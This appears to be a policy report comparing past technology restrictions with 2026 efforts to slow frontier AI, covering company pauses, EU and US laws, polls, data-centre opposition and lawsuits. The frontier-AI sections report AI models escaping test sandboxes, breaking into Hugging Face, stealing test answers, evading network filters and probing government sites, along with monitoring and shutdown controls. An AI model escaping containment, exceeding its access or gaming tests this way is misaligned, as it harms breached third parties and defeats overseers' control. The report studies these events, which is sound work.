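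Winning office did not make the policy last, because in 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the working lives of Germany's reactors, which offered the energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Very large protests followed in Germany, where state elections were due within weeks. Merkel suspended the extension and shut the oldest reactors, and the Greens then won control of Baden-Württemberg, which her party had governed for almost sixty years. An ethics commission recommended a phase-out, and parliament approved one that summer by a large majority.

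The Fukushima accident explains the timing of Germany's decision, but not the decision alone, since France and Britain saw the same news and kept their reactors. Germany also had an established party ready to take votes from any government that ignored the accident. Harrison's 10 to 30 points for protest may be too low if they leave out the movement's earlier work in building that party. His range is easier to defend for the 2011 protests alone, since an earlier government had already decided on a phase-out and Merkel's extension was only months old.

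Russia's invasion of Ukraine then made German electricity scarce and expensive. Belgium delayed its own phase-out, but Germany kept its last three reactors open for only a few extra months and closed them in April 2023. The Greens were back in government by then, so the phase-out had defenders in the cabinet when it became more expensive, unlike the landmine treaty in Finland. Germany could also burn more coal and import gas from elsewhere, whereas Finnish officers thought nothing could replace mines as cheaply. Reversing the phase-out would also have been difficult, because most of the German reactors had already closed and the operators of the rest had spent years preparing to shut them.

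Vattenfall, one of the companies affected by the phase-out, sought €4.7 billion in compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies a total of about €2.4 billion. A state can evidently overrule firms that lose from a restriction, at least if it is rich and willing to compensate them.

### How much a few chosen cases can prove

Six explanations for why limits last, each either present or absent, can combine in 64 ways. The four main cases and two additional ones cover at most six of those combinations. Several explanations also tend to occur together, as inspection and legal force do in arms treaties, so even close study of the cases cannot fully separate their effects. The cases are not independent either. The Natural Resources Defense Council worked on both CFCs and nuclear testing, and campaigners learn from earlier campaigns.

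These verdicts also depend on when they are made. In 2018, many people saw the thirty-year-old INF Treaty as a durable success, and in 2021 the landmine treaty had never lost a member. Europe's GM rules and the ozone treaty could look different in another twenty years.

A better study would choose its cases before knowing how they ended. Researchers could list every technology that scientific academies, legislatures or major newspapers described as dangerous between, say, 1950 and 2000, and draw a random sample. The sample would include some technologies that nobody protested against and some that nobody restricted. Maas's list could help identify forgotten cases, but it contains only technologies that people delayed or abandoned, so it cannot show how often restraint fails.

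For each technology, researchers would use documents from the time to record what governments and firms thought it was worth before any restriction. Two people should score each case independently, which would show how much entries like those for Cambridge and the missile treaties depend on the scorer. Analyzing durability requires the statistical methods that medical researchers use for survival times, because many restrictions are still in force and nobody knows how long they will last.

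Such a sample could show which features go with lasting limits, but not whether protest caused them. To test that, researchers need pressure that varied for reasons unrelated to the outcome. They could compare cities where it rained on the day of a planned rally, keeping some people at home, with cities where it stayed dry. They could also compare local referendums that passed with 51 percent of the vote with ones that failed with 49. The freeze campaign held votes in dozens of places, though few were that close. These methods work best for local decisions that are made many times. Researchers would learn much less from them about treaties between great powers, which are too rare to compare in large numbers.

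## What experts, firms and governments have done about frontier AI

By December 2026, companies and governments had put several partial limits on frontier AI. OpenAI had twice paused some of its own training, though it decided for itself when to resume. The EU could order a company to take a model off its market, and the United States had used export controls to cut off access to two models for several weeks. But no government had capped the capability of the models companies could build.

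### Letters, summits and promises up to 2024

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. The researchers endorsed 23 principles, one of which was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but none of the principles required anyone to postpone an experiment.

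The institute went further in March 2023 with an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, one of the signatories, launched an AI company the same year. Few of the signatories controlled a large training run, whereas Berg and his colleagues could stop their own experiments in 1974.

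In May 2023 the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a short statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It did not commit them to any action, but it probably helped bring the issue to governments' attention. In July seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, and in November Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

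At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This came close to a restriction, except that each company set its own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a shared feature of such companies' policies, and these conditions began to matter in 2026.

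### The Hugging Face breach and the employees' letter

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, the models escaped from the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models stole the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own work.

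On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing progress deliberately, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause", only the ability to have one later.

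Unlike most signatories of the 2023 letter, some of these people could have stopped work themselves, but they did not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that each company thought it would lose too much by slowing down alone, even if all of them would be safer moving slowly. Barrett gives the same reason for countries' failure to cut pollution.

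Other parts of the industry were resisting restrictions. On 24 July, 235 companies, including Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia, defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in an open letter. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on such models. OpenAI signed it later, having also supported the employees' letter. It was therefore backing a possible future slowdown while opposing a restriction that the government might impose much sooner.

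### Two pauses at OpenAI

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI suspended research runs in which its models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let the runs resume one by one under tighter controls. On 7 August it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its next model, Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). "Critical" is the highest level in the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

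On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from those that score well. OpenAI cited the breach and the finding about Astra. The pause was already over, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, and many research jobs involving Astra could not resume until they met stricter security rules. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

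The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. On 20 September an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, was training on search problems and was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network's filters and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Under its August rules, staff had to pause a run if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes, so they seem to have missed the deadline by about two hours.

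The wider pause apparently came several days after OpenAI stopped the affected run. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company decided on it hours after disclosing, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. But OpenAI attributed the pause to the gap in its network controls, in an explanation quoted in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026). It "subsequently decided" to pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. The full pause may therefore have lasted about six days instead of eleven.

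OpenAI could end either pause without a regulator's consent. Before ending the second, it required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to have testers attack the system again. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The leaders can also change the rules. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*, OpenAI has said it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August because its models were reaching the framework's highest danger levels.

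Neither pause bound OpenAI's competitors. Anthropic had committed to pausing if its models reached certain capabilities, but Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the company softened this commitment in February 2026. In August Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, although its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. It may have been right about its safeguards, but outsiders had little way to check.

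The pauses only delayed some of OpenAI's work, and by mid-November the company had released a later version of Astra. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, would not count that release as a failure of the pauses. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether companies choose to or have to.

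The pauses also left OpenAI better able to stop its models. It now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and a central control system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. But if staff spent most of those two and a half hours in September deciding what to do, the new system would have saved little time.

### Proposals for limits on every company

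On 3 September 2026, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, California and Illinois asked AI companies to agree on a common pace. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called for a framework that outsiders could verify, but proposed no threshold or penalty. The legislators said they still wanted government action but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. Their appeal suggests they did not think their own laws were enough to prevent a catastrophe.

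On 30 November, OpenAI made its own proposal, under which developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each one. One measure of capability would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company did not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it. A low threshold could stop a training run, but one well above current models would restrict nobody for some time.

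### What the EU can require

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, follow copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above this threshold in May 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

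The European Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

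The EU postponed other parts of the Act. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq. It delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028. The National Law Review notes that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

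The AI Office began by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU AI Act through the European Parliament, had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

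China also regulates the release of models. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion. These rules can keep a chatbot off the market, but they mainly govern the content it produces.

### California and New York

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure.

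| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations for the stricter duties | 10²⁶ operations; the main duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report incidents within 15 days | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours |
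| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In effect | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Can the regulator withdraw a model? | Yes | No | No |

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, and it shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But it counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured, and the Hugging Face breach injured nobody. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to evade their controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

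The laws also focus less on unreleased models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the California and EU rules, covers its released models and, in some cases, models it uses internally. The model mainly responsible for the breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. California does require large developers to summarize for the state any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

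### Washington's export controls and the fight over state laws

The US government took its strongest action without a law written for AI safety. In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the company had to delay its full release and limit who could use some versions. Nolan describes a process with few rules and little transparency. Even so, these controls did more than any AI safety law that year to stop American companies from selling their models. They restricted access to finished models but did not stop the companies from training better ones, and officials could lift the controls as quickly as they had imposed them.

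Federal rules on AI have changed with the president. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. By August 2026 the federal government had a voluntary review process for new models but had not published the details.

Trump and his allies have also tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules. An executive order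 cannot repeal a state law, so states could keep enforcing theirs unless a court or Congress intervened.

Some members of Congress wanted stricter federal rules. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026) called for mandatory rules, citing the breaches and the employees' letter, although the employees' request was modest.

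### International talks

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly governance dialogue, which is planned to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's 40 experts are to assess evidence without telling governments what to do, and they will not cover military uses. The United States and one other country voted against the panel's members when the Assembly approved them in February 2026. The panel could still help governments agree on the risks, as expert panels did for the ozone treaty, but those panels advised members of a treaty that already had binding limits.

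The United States and China have moved cautiously towards cooperation. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate their safety efforts. Soon afterwards, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and meant to stay there. Sharing information may make a later agreement easier, but it doesn't require either country to slow down. According to Uuk, EU officials were meanwhile considering pushing for a global AI deal after the US midterm elections.

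### Whether early rules lead to stronger ones

Supporters of modest early rules argue that governments cannot enforce a limit until they know who is training which models and have staff who can test them. The AI Act gives this view some support. The EU introduced the duties first and the powers to enforce them a year later, and its officials can now evaluate a model themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar case, recommending agreement on safeguards now and stronger rules as capabilities grow. OpenAI has an interest in starting with rules it can easily meet, but the argument is still plausible. The EU's permit system for GM crops, for example, existed for years before campaigners and sympathetic governments used it to stop approvals.

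Critics fear that a weak law will persuade politicians that they have dealt with the problem, as the American ban on CFC aerosols did. They can point to California and New York, which both left proposed safety requirements out of their laws. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut a model down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 included neither requirement. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on dangerous releases in 2025, but the amendments Hochul negotiated removed it.

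In California, Newsom had already vetoed the stronger bill, SB 1047, so the weaker law did not displace it. The new laws did not satisfy their sponsors, who were asking for more restraint within a year. The summer's breaches probably explain much of that demand, so it is too early to tell what would have happened without them. A federal law that overrode state laws and required only disclosure would block stronger rules more directly.

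Disclosure laws also build only some of the capacity that a stronger restriction would need. California's officials may learn from a company's report that one of its models is dangerous, but SB 53 gives them no power to stop the company from training it further.

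## What public pressure has done about frontier AI

By late 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Local residents had blocked or delayed many data centres, the facilities where companies train and run AI, but there is no good evidence that protesters, voters or plaintiffs had made a leading company give up training a model.

### Agreement and priority in the polls

The AP-NORC Center, a polling group linked to the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI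 under human control. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, which is President Trump's main reason for not slowing down.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, 72 percent of British respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023.

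None of these answers shows how many people would change their vote over AI. AP-NORC asked how much various goals should matter in AI policy, so a person could call human control extremely important and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices. Many voters apparently did vote based on prices in the November midterm elections. Ruddock (2026) writes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that affordability was at the top of many voters' minds. Many congressional candidates who campaigned on data centres, such as Michigan's Abdul El-Sayed, linked them to the cost of living.

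Voters who do care about AI also lack an obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. Politicians have less to fear from a majority that doesn't know which party to reward. The nuclear freeze also had a large majority in polls, but it never became binding.

### The groups that want a pause

PauseAI is the best-known group devoted to stopping frontier AI. Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026) traces it to 2023, when Joep Meindertsma, an engineer in Utrecht, began coordinating online with people who wanted an international pause on the most powerful systems. PauseAI now has chapters in 15 countries and trains volunteers to lobby their representatives. Its members want to prevent companies from building highly capable general-purpose systems until someone can show how to control them, but they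 do not object to all AI.

The group's protests have been small. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, said that people who truly understand the problem "tend to not like protesting". That may be part of the reason, but the danger from frontier AI is also harder to picture than radioactive milk teeth or a nerve gas leak.

Other campaigners have concentrated on legislators and public figures. By December 2025, the British group ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 members of the UK Parliament to back binding rules for the most powerful systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and there was strong public support for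 building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. The demand appealed to people who agree on little else, but no government adopted it.

A few activists went on hunger strike in 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India. Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London because he thought a brief PauseAI protest had been too easy to ignore. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that the strikers appealed to the companies instead of asking governments to act. The strikes attracted press coverage, but the companies went on training more capable models. Since each company says it would lose too much by slowing down alone, a hunger strike against one of them was unlikely to succeed even if its managers sympathised.

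In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat allegedly made by an activist. The activist was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and PauseAI already barred its members from breaking the law. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that confrontational tactics can draw attention to an issue, but that violence can bring down a whole movement.

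Workers have won clearer concessions than these groups. According to HIIG's *AI resistance* (2025), Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over the use of AI to write scripts. The contract that ended the strike stopped studios from requiring writers to use AI. More recently, Shaastra reports, employees of the crowdfunding company Kickstarter won contractual protection against being replaced by generative AI. Both groups could withhold work that their employers needed. But their contracts limit how one industry or company uses AI and don't restrict what developers build.

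### Why residents oppose data centres

The movement against data centres has become much larger than the campaign for a pause. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, counts 833 opposition groups in 49 states, about twice as many as a few months earlier.

Most opponents of data centres are fighting over local concerns rather than the dangers of advanced AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists voters' main concerns as electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. A large data centre can use as much power as a city, and residents fear that they will pay for the extra power lines. In northern Florida, Jamil Davis of the group Black Voters Matter asked people what was troubling them before he asked them to vote. He told Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters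 in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time.

Pollution is another motive, especially in Black neighbourhoods already beside heavy industry. Mahoney traces much of the current movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. In rural Texas, people also resented tax breaks for data centres. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that residents saw the same officials close schools for lack of money and give billions to data centres.

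### Counting the blocked projects

Two organisations have tried to measure the effect of local opposition. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counts projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. Its report *Q1 2026* describes that quarter as the most disruptive on record. Relae counts only cancellations that followed community pushback.

| Quarter of 2026 | Tracker | What it counted | Projects | Planned investment |
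|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Second | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

The second-quarter figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Relae counted 16 canceled projects in the third quarter, more than double the seven in the same quarter of 2025. This count leaves out delays, so the drop from the second quarter does not mean that opposition collapsed. Of the 16 projects, local governments formally refused seven and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026).

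These totals probably overstate what opponents achieved. A delay may last only a few months. Some projects would have failed anyway because the developer could not find enough power or customers, and developers sometimes apply in several places when they intend to build in only one. The formal refusals are the best evidence of influence, since officials turned down an actual proposal.

### Moratoria and ballot measures

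Early in 2026, legislators in 14 states proposed moratoriums on data centres, with sponsors from both parties. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. New York became the first state with a moratorium on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order pausing state environmental permits for new "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind, for up to a year. The legislature had already passed a bill for a one-year moratorium, but Hochul chose to act on her own (Hughes, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, 2026). Her order halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

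Public pressure very likely influenced Hochul, who was running for re-election and had a bill from the legislature on a subject that angered voters. But she did not promise to keep data centres out. Her announcement, in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, sets aside a year to write rules that would protect electricity customers and help towns get millions of dollars from new projects. If those rules work as she intends, New York will build data centres on better terms for its residents.

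Local governments have gone further. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that many now adopt restrictions before any developer has proposed a project. On 3 November, people in at least ten states voted directly on data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a count of 41 local measures, in which voters sided against data centres everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota. In Ohio, ten cities and villages changed their charters to restrict large data centres, several with more than 70 percent of the vote.

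Mahoney reports that 77 percent of all those voting opposed the data centres. This figure overstates national opposition, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, in places where opponents had already organised. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives a more representative figure. But unlike a poll, a charter amendment binds a town council, and later councils usually cannot remove it without another vote of residents.

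### Whether local bans limit AI or move it

When a town refuses a data centre, it makes a decision about land use, and the effect on AI depends on whether the developer can build elsewhere. If the developer builds the same data centre in the next county six months later, AI companies lose six months on one site. If no other site has enough power, they lose the computing capacity altogether.

Nobody seems to have tracked how many of the refused projects reappeared elsewhere. The closest evidence is the industry's total spending. Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, notes that investment in data centres kept rising through the second quarter of 2026 despite the blocked projects. Local opposition therefore did not cause a general halt, though spending might have risen faster without it.

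Training a frontier model is probably harder to obstruct than running one for the public. A company needs only a few very large sites for training and can build them wherever they are accepted. Running models for a billion users takes many more data centres, so a shortage of sites may raise the price of using AI before it delays the next model. Companies can also build abroad, though they may meet similar resistance there. Shaastra describes protests over water and power in Mumbai and Visakhapatnam, where Amazon, Google and the Indian firm Adani plan enormous data centres.

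The rules also don't distinguish dangerous computing from harmless computing. A zoning ban blocks a data center that would have streamed films, but it doesn't stop a company from training a model in another state. These bans are therefore an imprecise way to address the risk of losing control of AI, though they work as intended for people worried about their electricity bills.

A national moratorium would leave developers fewer ways to avoid it. Some leading House Democrats called for one in November, after their party won control of Congress. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine had called for statewide pauses, and the governor-elect of Texas had urged her predecessor to impose one. If large states with cheap land and power joined New York, developers would find it much harder to relocate within the United States.

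### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the same elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on a campaign as long as they do not coordinate with the candidate. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that they spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a total of $250 million, but that includes cryptocurrency companies, which spent more than $64 million on Ohio's Senate race alone.

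The AI money came mainly from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Its goals overlap with those of some campaigners, but because it depends on an AI company's money, it reflects disagreement between firms more than public pressure. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, is closer to an example of public pressure. It spent $612,000 against a Republican candidate in North Carolina, who lost.

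The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future, which opposed AI regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

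In November, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent between $4 million and $5 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the AI-backed candidates who lost were Republicans, in a year when Republicans lost many competitive seats, so their defeats are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Republicans whom Public First had supported also lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in key races. That seems likely, though nobody has yet separated the effect of this anger from that of high prices.

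Georgia's election had a more direct result. Democrats won a third seat on the state's five-member Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity companies, giving them control of it for the first time since 1996. Data centres' effect on utility bills had been a leading issue when they won the first two seats in 2025. The new majority can decide how to split the cost of new power plants between data centres and households, but it has no say over what the data centres' computers are used for.

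### Lawsuits to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*), which no legislature had done.

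No American statute forbids training a dangerous model, so the plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over unlawful or unfair business practices. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and AI that improves itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which means harm to the health or comfort of a whole community. As evidence, they cite models that escaped from tests and attacked government websites, and statements by the companies' own leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

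Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property of their own, which is presumably why the four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. The companies are likely to attack this point first. A judge may also hesitate to halt an entire industry over harm that has mostly not happened yet, and may think a decision this large belongs to Congress. The 1984 lawsuit over CFCs asked for much less, since it sought only to hold the EPA to its own proposal.

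No court had ruled on the case by mid-November, and so far it has produced publicity but has not changed what the companies do. Even without an injunction, it could matter if it survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, because the plaintiffs could then demand internal documents about risks that disclosure laws let companies describe in their own words.

State attorneys general are asking for narrower orders. Their cases are not strictly public pressure, since they are officials, though most of them are elected. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight other states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves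 or others. These states want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models share human values.

When Florida filed its request in September, an OpenAI spokesman said the company had already paused training its most capable models. The state does not appear to have forced the pause. OpenAI attributed it to the gap in its network controls, and resumed training while Florida's request was still pending.

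## How far the past cases carry over to frontier AI

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division all said publicly that AI development should slow down (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). DuPont took twelve years to reach a similar point on CFCs. But AI is worth far more to its makers, its users and their governments than CFCs were.

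### Frontier AI beside the four cases

| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | CFCs, 1987 | GM crops in Europe, 1999 | Nuclear weapons, 1982 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A small group of laboratories | A few large chemical firms | A few seed companies | Two superpowers, a few other states | Four main sellers of closed models, many open-weight developers |
| Substitutes | Weakened bacteria | Available but expensive | Ordinary crops | None | Existing models, for most users |
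| Military value | Little | Little | None | Very high | High |
| Commercial value | Little at first | Poor in America, better in Europe | Low in Europe | Limited to contractors | Very high |
| Detecting violations | Hard | Possible through air measurements | Fairly easy | Easy for missiles, hard for components | Easy to find data centres, hard to see what they train |
| Visible harm | None | Ozone hole | None, but a recent beef scandal | Hiroshima, fallout | Break-ins by escaped models |
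| Expert agreement | On a pause, less on the danger | Strong by 1988 | Official advisers saw no special danger | Divided | On slowing down, not on stopping |
| Benefits to ordinary users | None yet | Large but replaceable | Few | Deterrence, according to supporters | Large, with over a billion users |

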